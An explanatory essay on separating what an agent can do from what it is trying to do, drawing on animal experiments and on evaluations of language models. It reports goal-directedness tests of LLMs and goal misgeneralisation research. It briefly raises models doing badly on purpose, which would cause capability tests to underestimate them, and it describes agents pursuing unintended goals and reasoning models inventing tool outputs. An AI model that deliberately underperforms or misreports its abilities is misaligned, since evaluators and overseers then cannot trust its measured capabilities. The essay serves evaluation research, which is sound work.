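In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had lacked a reason to use it.

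The ten days of wandering without food must have taught the third group something, because a single meal was not enough to teach the route. The rats that found food from the start had also had one meal by day 2, and they took many more days to get as good as the third group was after its meal on day 11. The third group may have learned a map of the whole maze, or only which turnings were dead ends. Either would have let them improve quickly once there was food to reach.

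Ormrod (2008) explains that early behaviourists equated learning with a change in behaviour. Tolman used the term "latent learning" for learning that behaviour doesn't reveal. His evidence for it also cast doubt on the idea that animals learn only through reward.

The maze was the same on day 12 as on day 10, so the improvement can't be due to an easier test. This is an advantage over simplifying the task, which may let a subject pass without the competence. But the method gives a clear answer only if behaviour improves. If the rats had kept wandering after day 11, the reason might have been that they had learned nothing or that they didn't like the food.

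### Persistence in pheasants

Motivation can also produce successes that look like intelligence. Biologists often give animals a container with food inside and treat those that open it as the better problem solvers. In *A problem with problem solving*, van Horik and Madden (2016) tested this assumption on 200 pheasant chicks reared under the same conditions.

Each chick could walk into a chamber where one mealworm lay in the open and another was visible inside a transparent container. In the first task the chick had to knock the lid off a small plastic cup, and in the second it had to tip the cup over. Half of the chicks later had a third task, removing the lid of a dish by pulling a wire loop or levering up a matchstick. The chicks had two minutes for each attempt and tried each task on two consecutive days.

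In Van Horik and Madden's study, between 43% and 50% of the chicks that took a free worm on their first attempt at each task also got the worm in the container. The successful chicks had taken the free worm sooner and pecked at the container more. If they had understood the problem or learned from solving it, they should have been quicker the second time, but the average time to open the cup went from 36 to 42 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 20 chicks that opened the dish twice, 9 used a different method the second time. Van Horik and Madden concluded that differences in motivation alone could explain which chicks succeeded.

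Two attempts leave little room for learning, though. The time to open the dish fell from 37 to 24 seconds, and with more than 20 chicks or a third attempt this might have become a clear improvement. The chicks may also have differed in how motivated they were on the day, rather than in how persistent they were in general. Their speed of approach and number of pecks varied a good deal from one day to the next, and success with the cups did not predict success with the dish.

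Other chicks got an empty dish. Of the 17 that took the free worm, 12 removed the lid, compared with 38 of 83 when the dish held a worm. Most chicks that could see the worm pecked at the lid, where pecking was useless, while those with an empty dish mostly pecked at the loop and the matchstick. With so few chicks, the difference in success may be partly luck, but it suggests that a stronger incentive can worsen performance by drawing attention to the wrong place.

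Motivation can also fade during a test. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes an experiment in which marmosets took a very easy memory test, then a long series of harder ones, then the easy one again. They did better than chance both times, but worse the second time. They had already shown that they could do it, so they had probably lost interest. A simple way to check for this is to repeat an easy item at the end of any long session.

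### Capability as success when trying

Philosophers have long explained a human ability, such as swimming, as something a person would do if she tried. The definition also works for AI systems. A model can do X if, under some suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way the tester samples the model's answers. A model that fails with one prompt may therefore still have the capability if another prompt brings it out.

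The word "reliably" rules out lucky guesses. The reference to trying rules out cases where a model gets the right answer while doing something else. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model will give the right answer without adding the numbers.

Testers can define trying by how a system's answers change with the question, even if the system has no intentions. If a model is trying to add, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes, and stay the same when only the wording does. A model that answers 56 for 23 plus 34 and 57 for 24 plus 34, however the tester phrases the question, passes this test because it is adding, though badly enough to get both answers wrong. A model that answers 57 both times isn't adding, even though its first answer is correct.

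If evaluators can tell when a model wasn't trying, they can leave out those answers and score only the rest. Say a model gets 100 chemistry questions, refuses 70 of them and answers 27 of the other 30 correctly. Its overall score is 27%, but its score on the questions it tried is 90%. The 90% figure is a better estimate of what the model can do, provided the 30 questions are as hard as the 70. If the model mostly refuses hard questions, 90% is too high. The estimate also becomes less reliable as refusals increase, because it is based on fewer answers.

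A well-known objection to defining ability as success when one tries concerns people who can't bring themselves to try. Someone terrified of spiders would succeed in picking one up if she tried, so the definition counts her as able to do it, but most people would say that she can't. A model that always refuses is in a similar position, and whether to call it capable depends on why the tester is asking. A developer who wants to know if the model could help make a weapon should count it as capable, since users may find a way around the refusals. A chemist who needs an answer today for legitimate work gets no more help from it than from a model that doesn't know the answer.

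A model might also do badly on purpose, in which case even a careful test of its best effort could underestimate it.

### Measuring goal-directedness with blocks

Some models do a task less well than they could, without refusing it or failing completely. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures had often equated goal-directedness with success, so a weak model would look unmotivated even if it did its best.

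The experiment takes place in a simple world of text. The model writes commands, such as one to measure a block or to stack it on another, and a program replies with the result. There are three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The measurements contain random errors, typically about 10% of the block's height. The instructions explain this and mention that the model can measure a block more than once.

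Repeating measurements makes mistakes much less likely. If one block is 9 cm tall and another 8 cm, a model that measures each once will get them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. If it measures each ten times and compares the averages, the chance of a mistake is less than 1%.

There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring as often as necessary.
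- Cognitive effort: given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as close as possible in height, and state the answer.
- Plan and execute: work out the same division and then build it, while the program turns one action in five into a random one and adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to one reply in five.
- Combined task: do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

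Everitt and colleagues also tested the skills that these tasks require one at a time. In one subtask, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. In others, it had to list possible arrangements, calculate the heights of the towers in an arrangement, pick the best arrangement from several, or build one described in the instructions.

They then used the subtasks to estimate how well the model would do on a main task if it used its skills fully. For the two-block tower, a simulation starts with the true heights and adds errors like those the model made when it had only to estimate a height. It picks the two blocks that now seem tallest and records how tall they really are together. Everitt and colleagues ran this 10,000 times for each setting and took the average. A second simulation picks two blocks at random. The score is

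$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of capabilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Here is an invented example. A model builds towers that average 17 cm, two random blocks would average 15 cm, and the model would reach 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it did in the subtask. Its goal-directedness is

$$\frac{17 - 15}{18 - 15} \approx 0.67$$

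A second model might also build 17 cm towers but be worse at estimating heights, so that 17 cm is the best it can do. Its goal-directedness would be 1. A score of 0 means the model does no better than choosing at random, and a negative score means it does worse. A score clearly above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

### What the models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most did not use their capabilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though this could be due to chance.

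The models often took too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and continued without doing so. Its towers were not the best possible. This is a fairly clear case of "could but did not", because the model had identified the better method and had the means to use it.

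A model's goal-directedness score can differ from its success on a task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so their scores were low. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but their scores were very high because they built about equally well in the building subtask and the full task.

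The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, where a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, and could then rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness depends partly on the model and not only on the task. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and they think establishing this would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas.

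They also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation directly, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its two-block towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model did far worse than it could have by using its capabilities fully. So either the encouragement was too weak, or something other than motivation also held the model back.

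### Other reasons for a low score

The method assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model is also careless in the subtasks, its capabilities will look lower than they are, and its goal-directedness will look higher. In the invented example, suppose the first model also measures carelessly in the subtask, and the testers estimate its best possible tower at 17.2 cm instead of 18. Its score rises from 0.67 to 0.91 with no change in its towers. Everitt and colleagues argue that the assumption must be roughly right, because otherwise the models would have scored close to 1 everywhere. This supports the claim that models try harder in the subtasks, but it can't show that they try as hard as possible.

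A low score can also come from missing ability. A model may estimate heights well and list arrangements well, but lose track when it has to do both. Combining tasks is arguably a separate skill, and no subtask measures it. Everitt and colleagues tested whether the drop occurred because models get worse as their context grows longer, and found that this did not explain it. They also read the models' reasoning, which showed that the models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Confusion about the task is therefore unlikely to be the cause. It is harder to rule out that measuring five blocks carefully while planning two towers is more difficult than measuring one.

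A model may also stop early for a good reason. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking 50 measurements. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model pursuing another goal would also get a low score.

The formula becomes unreliable when a model has little capability to use. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses puzzle cases for measures of this kind, including a stone that craves cheese and a mouse that collects black holes. For the stone, the formula divides zero by zero, because the stone gets no cheese either at random or at its best, even though taking capabilities into account should in principle help with such cases. A milder version of the problem occurs when a model's best possible result is only slightly better than random. If a model could build a tower of at most 15.5 cm and random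 choices reach 15 cm, an extra 2 mm raises its score by 0.4. If it could reach 18 cm, the same 2 mm raises its score by less than 0.07.

All eight models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models would do. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the program's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this sort of test with an examination of the model's internal activity. A language model had to find its way to a goal on a grid that it could see in full. The researchers first gave it ordinary capability tests, because an agent that keeps failing may be unable to do better. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids of different sizes and with different numbers of obstacles. They also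 checked whether its internal activity contained information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. If that information is missing, a wrong turn is less likely to be due to a lack of effort.

### Tendencies with an ideal range

On the block tasks, more goal-directedness is always better. Most other propensities have an ideal band, so their strength $\theta$ has to lie between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. With the adjustments that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make for narrow bands, their full formula is

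$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

Here $r$ is half the width of the band and $a'$ is the adjusted slope. Dividing by $\sigma(a'r)^2$ makes success certain in the middle of the band.

The choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars has limits of −3 and 1, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated where several models fall on this scale without instructions about risk. GPT-4o scored −1.34, near the middle of the band. With $a = 1$, the formula gives it a 99% chance of choosing correctly. Llama 3.2, at −2.79, is almost too reckless and has a 63% chance. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, at 1.10, is slightly too cautious and has a 49% chance. All three can presumably compare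 the expected values of 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the differences come from their attitudes to risk.

To estimate these positions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red or blue, caution about risk, introversion, and a tendency to answer without knowing enough. They kept the questions easy so that a wrong answer would usually reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability. They instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other to different degrees. A model's estimated position is the value of $\theta$ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

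Most models shifted as instructed, with correlations of 0.9 or more between the instruction and the estimate. Everitt and colleagues had found that encouragement helped only somewhat. The results are compatible, because an instruction to take risks specifies which option to choose, whereas "really go for it" doesn't specify what to do differently. Telling Gemini to measure every block ten times might have helped more, but it would have supplied part of the solution.

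Knowing about propensities improved predictions of success only modestly. For each model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right. They used 360 questions about short passages, half of which the passages didn't answer. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, a program that had only ratings of the abilities each question required identified the one it got right about 67% of the time, on average, for models with a neutral instruction. Adding ratings for the tendency to answer without knowing enough raised this to about 69%.

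These questions were a favourable case for propensities, because a model could fail half of them by answering. On six ordinary tests, including law school and civil service exams, propensities made almost no difference when the program had trained on other questions from the same tests. When the program predicted results on a test it had never seen, propensities added about two percentage points, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. Propensities therefore seem to help mainly in predicting results on unfamiliar tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect them to matter more when models act as agents over long periods, but they haven't tested this.

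In October 2026 Romero and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities, including impatience for rewards, need for power, competitiveness and respect for tradition. They released 8,376 questions, which a language model had written to fit particular bands on a seven-step scale. A second model judged the band for each question without seeing the intended one. Its band matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one step at both ends for 83.2%.

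This checks the questions and does not measure the propensities of any AI system. It also doesn't show that each question tests only the propensity it was written for, since the second model judged every question under a single heading. Each question detects a bias in only one direction, so it takes a mixture of questions to tell whether a model has too much or too little of a tendency.

### Reluctance to answer

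A model's reluctance to commit to an answer can look like a failure to understand people. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on several tests of social understanding. In one story from a test about faux pas, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new home, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. GPT-4 recognised that Lisa had said something she shouldn't have. But when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information. The test counts this answer as wrong, and GPT-4 scored below people.

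Strachan and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and this time it answered correctly. It had already made the inference but had not committed to it because the story never states what Lisa knew.

Llama 2 had scored higher than both people and GPT-4 on the original question. To check both models' results, Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the stories in which the speaker probably did know, or in which there was no clue either way. GPT-4 adjusted its answers to the evidence, whereas Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story suggested. Llama 2 had probably been relying on a bias that happened to fit the test, and GPT-4's lower score came from caution. Both models are long out of date, but a cautious model can still lose marks on a test that accepts only definite answers.

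### Willingness to guess

The opposite tendency, to answer without knowing, varies widely among the models of late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It then reports the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort and Carbon at a high setting, so the conditions differed slightly.

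A test that counts only correct answers would miss these differences. Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers. If the second guesses on 4% of them, it gives one or two. Both score 60%, but a user who can't check the answers would be much better off with the second model.

How much a model should guess depends on how wrong answers are scored. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, it should always guess, since it might be right. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A model that learned from tests without penalties may have picked up a habit of guessing that suits those tests but is harmful elsewhere.

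The share of wrong answers depends on ability as well as propensity, because a model can decline the right questions only if it can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong. A model that guesses a lot may be overconfident, or it may detect its own uncertainty and answer anyway. Interpreting the share also requires the number of correct answers, since a model that declined every question would score 0% wrong but be useless.

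A tester can adapt Tolman and Honzik's method by announcing a heavy penalty for wrong answers and asking the same questions again. If the model then declines most of the questions it got wrong the first time and still answers most of those it got right, it could already tell them apart but had lacked a reason to act on the difference. If it declines both kinds equally often, it has become more cautious but probably can't tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

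## Why behaviour alone does not separate mistakes from goals

An animal that keeps ending up with the smaller of two rewards may prefer it or may be making a mistake. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, let two chimpanzees choose between dishes that each held one to six sweets. The dish that the chooser pointed to went to the other chimpanzee, and the chooser got the remaining dish, so it had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger. Neither chimpanzee learned to do this consistently, and both mostly pointed to the larger amount. But when Arabic numerals, which both had learned, replaced the sweets, the chimpanzees immediately chose the smaller number and got more sweets.

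It seems natural to suppose that the chimpanzees always wanted more sweets and had learned the rule, but couldn't stop themselves from pointing at the bigger pile when they could see the sweets. They did well with numerals from the first trial, so they must have learned the rule in the earlier sessions. If choices simply revealed preferences, we would have to conclude that the chimpanzees wanted fewer sweets when they saw sweets and more when they saw numerals.

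In a later review, *Primate Numerical Competence*, Boysen and Hallberg explain that the task began as preparation for a study of deception and that they had expected it to be easy. Increasing the difference from one sweet against two to one against six didn't help. Five chimpanzees in a follow-up chose correctly on only 26% to 31% of trials. An animal guessing because it hadn't understood the task would have been right about half the time, so something was biasing them towards the wrong dish.

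Generosity towards the partner can't explain this failure, because Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found it even when nobody received the chosen sweets. The sight of food wasn't the only cause either, because the group did not do significantly better with piles of gravel instead of sweets, although two of the five animals improved somewhat.

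Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 apes from four species with raisins. The apes received the dish they did not choose. After 30 sessions, six of them, including two chimpanzees, had learned to choose the smaller amount in every condition, but a chimpanzee called Jahaga had not. When one dish was empty and the other held four raisins, she pointed to the empty dish on only 1 of her last 40 trials and got nothing on the other 39. She plainly wanted raisins, because in an earlier phase, when apes received whatever they chose, she had picked the largest amount on every trial for three sessions in a row.

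### The circle of ability and goal

Jahaga's failure is easy to interpret because there was separate evidence of what she wanted. Without such evidence, the reasoning would be circular, because inferring a goal from a failure requires knowing what the agent can do, and measuring what it can do requires knowing that it was trying. Defining capability as success when trying doesn't avoid this circularity, and neither does the goal-directedness formula, since both still require testers to know when the agent was trying.

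Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe a similar dependence among an agent's behaviour, its goal and its world model, meaning its expectations about what each action will lead to. Planning uses a goal and a world model to work out how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use behaviour and a world model to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues proved that behaviour and goals can likewise be used to infer the world model.

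Their proof concerns agents that accept instructions made up of several steps. The observer offers the agent a choice between two such goals, and its first move indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices reveal how the environment works. If the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is at most a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, the error in an estimated probability $P$ is at most

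$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a 50% chance, an agent that handles 101 steps with $\delta = 0.1$ gives an estimate within about 7.5 percentage points. But the method works only because the observer already knows what the agent is trying to do. If the agent ignored its instructions, its choices would mean something else.

### Two doors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little behaviour reveals when both the goal and the ability are unknown. They represent what an agent wants by a reward function $R$, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases and mistakes.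 An explanation of the agent is a pair that produces the observed policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose an agent always takes the left of two doors. At least three pairs fit:

| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner | Which door would the agent like a helper to open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Left |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Right |
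| 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards are | It doesn't matter |

Three agents might all go left every time for different reasons. The first wants to go left and chooses accordingly. The second wants to go right but always chooses the opposite of what it wants. The third has no goals. An observer who only wants to predict what the agents will do can ignore these differences, but they matter to someone who wants to help an agent or judge whether it failed.

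The same construction works for any policy, however complicated. The first pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second reverses the signs of the rewards and the planner. The third uses a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove more generally that any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough.

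Two milder kinds of ambiguity were already known. Doubling every reward doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, so no experiment can detect it, but this is harmless. Two goals may also lead to the same action in one setting and different actions in another, and an observer can tell them apart by watching the agent in more settings, if the agent always chooses well. Watching for longer doesn't solve the two-door problem, because the three pairs still fit even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

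A helper who doesn't know the reward function can't rule out a large loss either. Suppose one of two doors is worth 1 to the agent and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. A helper who always opens the left-hand door loses 2 points if the agent wanted the right-hand one, which is the worst possible result. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, but no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem from earlier work, which states that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible course of action.

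### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. The theory that an agent wants the right door but always acts against that goal seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with a standard measure of complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that describes something.

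Any pair that fits the agent contains its whole policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the pair in which the agent wants nothing is hardly more complicated than the policy, since a short program can build it by adding "ignore the rewards". In symbols, with $p_\pi$ for the planner that ignores rewards and small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two short programs,

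$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1, \qquad K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2$$

Together these give

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

The explanation that the agent wants nothing is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and so is the explanation that it wants to do exactly what it does and never makes mistakes.

A sensible explanation of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what they wanted would have to include how much the digits changed each price. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. So the sensible explanation contains choices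 that can't be inferred from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation is longer but don't prove it, and they doubt that anyone could state the claim precisely without already having solved the problem.

The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on that step. The sensible explanation is that a person wants certain things and pursues them imperfectly. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives an explanation only a few symbols longer, in which the person wants the opposite and is extremely bad at getting it.

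A few extra symbols could matter, because if each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But which of the two versions is shorter depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that some artificial languages would make the sensible explanation the shortest of all, but someone would already have to know the right answer to pick a language for that purpose.

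### Assumptions about typical errors

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions include a view of what it is to choose well. In the two-door case, assuming that agents rarely pick the worse of two options in plain sight is enough to make the perverse agent very unlikely.

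The reply that such assumptions break the tie is correct, but everything then depends on choosing good ones. A common choice in inverse reinforcement learning is that agents are noisily rational, so that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. For two options,

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Apply this to a chimpanzee that makes the choice leading to more sweets on 29% of trials. The formula gives

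$$\beta(R_{\text{more}} - R_{\text{fewer}}) = \ln\frac{0.29}{0.71} \approx -0.9$$

Since $\beta$ is positive, the chimpanzee must prefer fewer sweets to more. The same calculation gives the opposite result when numerals are used. The assumption allows for random errors, but the chimpanzees' errors were not random.

A better error model would include a pull towards the larger pile. But the evidence for that pull comes from comparing the two versions of the task, and the comparison alone doesn't establish which version shows the real preference. Perhaps the chimpanzees enjoyed pointing at large piles so much that they gave up sweets to do it. That goal would fit the choices between sweets and between numerals, and most of those between piles of gravel. Background knowledge counts against it, because chimpanzees need food and elsewhere they reliably take the larger amount when they get to keep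 it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that good models of human error are very hard to find. In what he calls the "easy" goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after every possible series of experiences, and we have to work out a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

His main argument concerns systems that are supposed to do better than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of an expert makes the same mistakes as the expert. To improve on her, a system needs a model of her mistakes, which specifies the parts of her behaviour to drop. The usual training method, rewarding accurate predictions, can't supply this, because a prediction is equally accurate whether the predicted act was wise or foolish.

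Simple error models work in narrow areas. A driver wants to arrive safely and soon, and most departures from the best route are slips. Christiano doubts that such models work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear what a perfect decision would be. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and describing how they depart from rationality may be as hard as describing their behaviour completely.

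One could try to derive the errors from a theory of how minds work. Some psychologists treat biases as a sensible use of limited time and computation in the conditions where humans evolved. This would greatly narrow the possible planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which would make using contraception a mistake.

We may still be able to infer goals, but these arguments show that doing so requires an assumption from outside the behaviour. Some assumptions are better supported than others. Biology supports the assumption that chimpanzees want food. For other people, we can draw on our own experience of wanting things and failing to get them. Assumptions about an AI system's goals have neither kind of support, although its developers know what they trained it to do.

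### Skills that survive and goals that don't

Even knowing how developers trained an agent may not be enough to tell what goal it is pursuing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by trial and error on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

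Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Because the agents could still get through levels, Langosco and colleagues attributed the failure to the agents' goal. They called this goal misgeneralisation and distinguished it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. In a second set of experiments, they trained new agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, and these agents missed the coin much less often.

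The agents' behaviour fitted the goal "go right", but it also fitted the goal of reaching the end wall. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going. But one of the agent's two parts, the critic, did seem to associate the wall with reward. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor, the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference.

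The diagnosis also depends on what counts as skill. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognise the coin in an unfamiliar place. An agent that wanted the coin but could identify it only beside a wall would also run past one placed elsewhere. This would be a failure of perception, which is normally counted as part of ability. The agents' intact jumping and dodging don't rule it out, because neither requires recognising a coin. The new agents trained with some randomly placed coins show what such agents can learn, but they don't show whether the original ones could already recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

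Scores alone do not separate mistakes from goals either. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with standard training did 3.63% better than a comparison would suggest, and says it is plausible that the agent had only become better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A higher score after retraining could likewise come from better survival, with no change in the goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues tightened Langosco and colleagues' definition, which required only that the agent do badly at the intended task while still acting as if it had a goal. They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well, for example from a better prompt or a little extra training, much more quickly than from scratch. On this definition, an agent that runs past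 the coin has the wrong goal only if brief training would get it to collect the coin. If it needed to learn from scratch what a coin looks like, it would lack the capability.

One of their examples fits this definition well. They gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as $j + o - 6$ by first asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could do the sum, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

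Another example shows why the kind of failure matters. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. Turning its view upside down left it stuck near the edge of the map, which did little harm. When the expert was replaced by a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see its own negative rewards throughout.

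Both definitions rest on assumptions like those in the two-door problem. To test their definition, Langosco and colleagues compared how likely a path through a small maze was for an agent heading for some square and for a policy without a goal. A path to the wrong square was about eight million times as likely to come from an agent with a goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere, the estimated probability of a goal was only 7%. But the test allowed only one kind of goal, reaching a square. A reward for making exactly the lost policy's moves would have fitted its behaviour perfectly. The restriction is sensible for a maze, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful list of goals is hard to find in more complex settings.

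The same doubt arises with newer systems. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, one version of the grid also contained a key that opened nothing. The language model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model may have developed a minor goal of collecting keys, or it may have wrongly assumed that it would need one.

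### When the goal is already known

Even an observer who knows that an agent is competent and what it wants may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent that always chooses what it expects to work best, and whose expectations are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it.

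Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Some patients have healthy blood pressure and some don't. Both the AI and the observer know how each treatment works out for these patients as they are. Now the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everybody healthy blood pressure. With numbers that match those of Bellot and colleagues:

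| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have healthy blood pressure anyway and recover | 20% | 40% |
| Patients whose blood pressure the drug would change | 60% | 60% |
| Possible recovery rate with the drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |

Nobody has observed how the 60% would respond to either treatment with healthy blood pressure. The AI may believe that treatment 1 would cure most of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. Both beliefs are consistent with everything it has done and seen. The advantage it expects from treatment 1 could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

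If the new condition had been common during the observations, the prediction would be much easier. Suppose 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and those who both had it and recovered made up 45% of all patients under treatment 0 and 90% under treatment 1. Only the outcomes for the other 10% are unknown, so the recovery rate must lie between 45% and 55% for treatment 0, and between 90% and 100% for treatment 1. The AI will choose treatment 1 whatever it believes about that 10%. When there is no other information about the patient, Bellot and colleagues' theorem reduces to this comparison: an observer can rule out an option exactly when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative.

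This limit differs from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, where the observer knows everything the agent will do but not what it wants. In the medical example, the observer knows what the agent wants but not what it believes about untested cases, so a surprising choice in a new setting may come from a reasonable belief, without a planning mistake or a change of goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

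### Goals as interpretations

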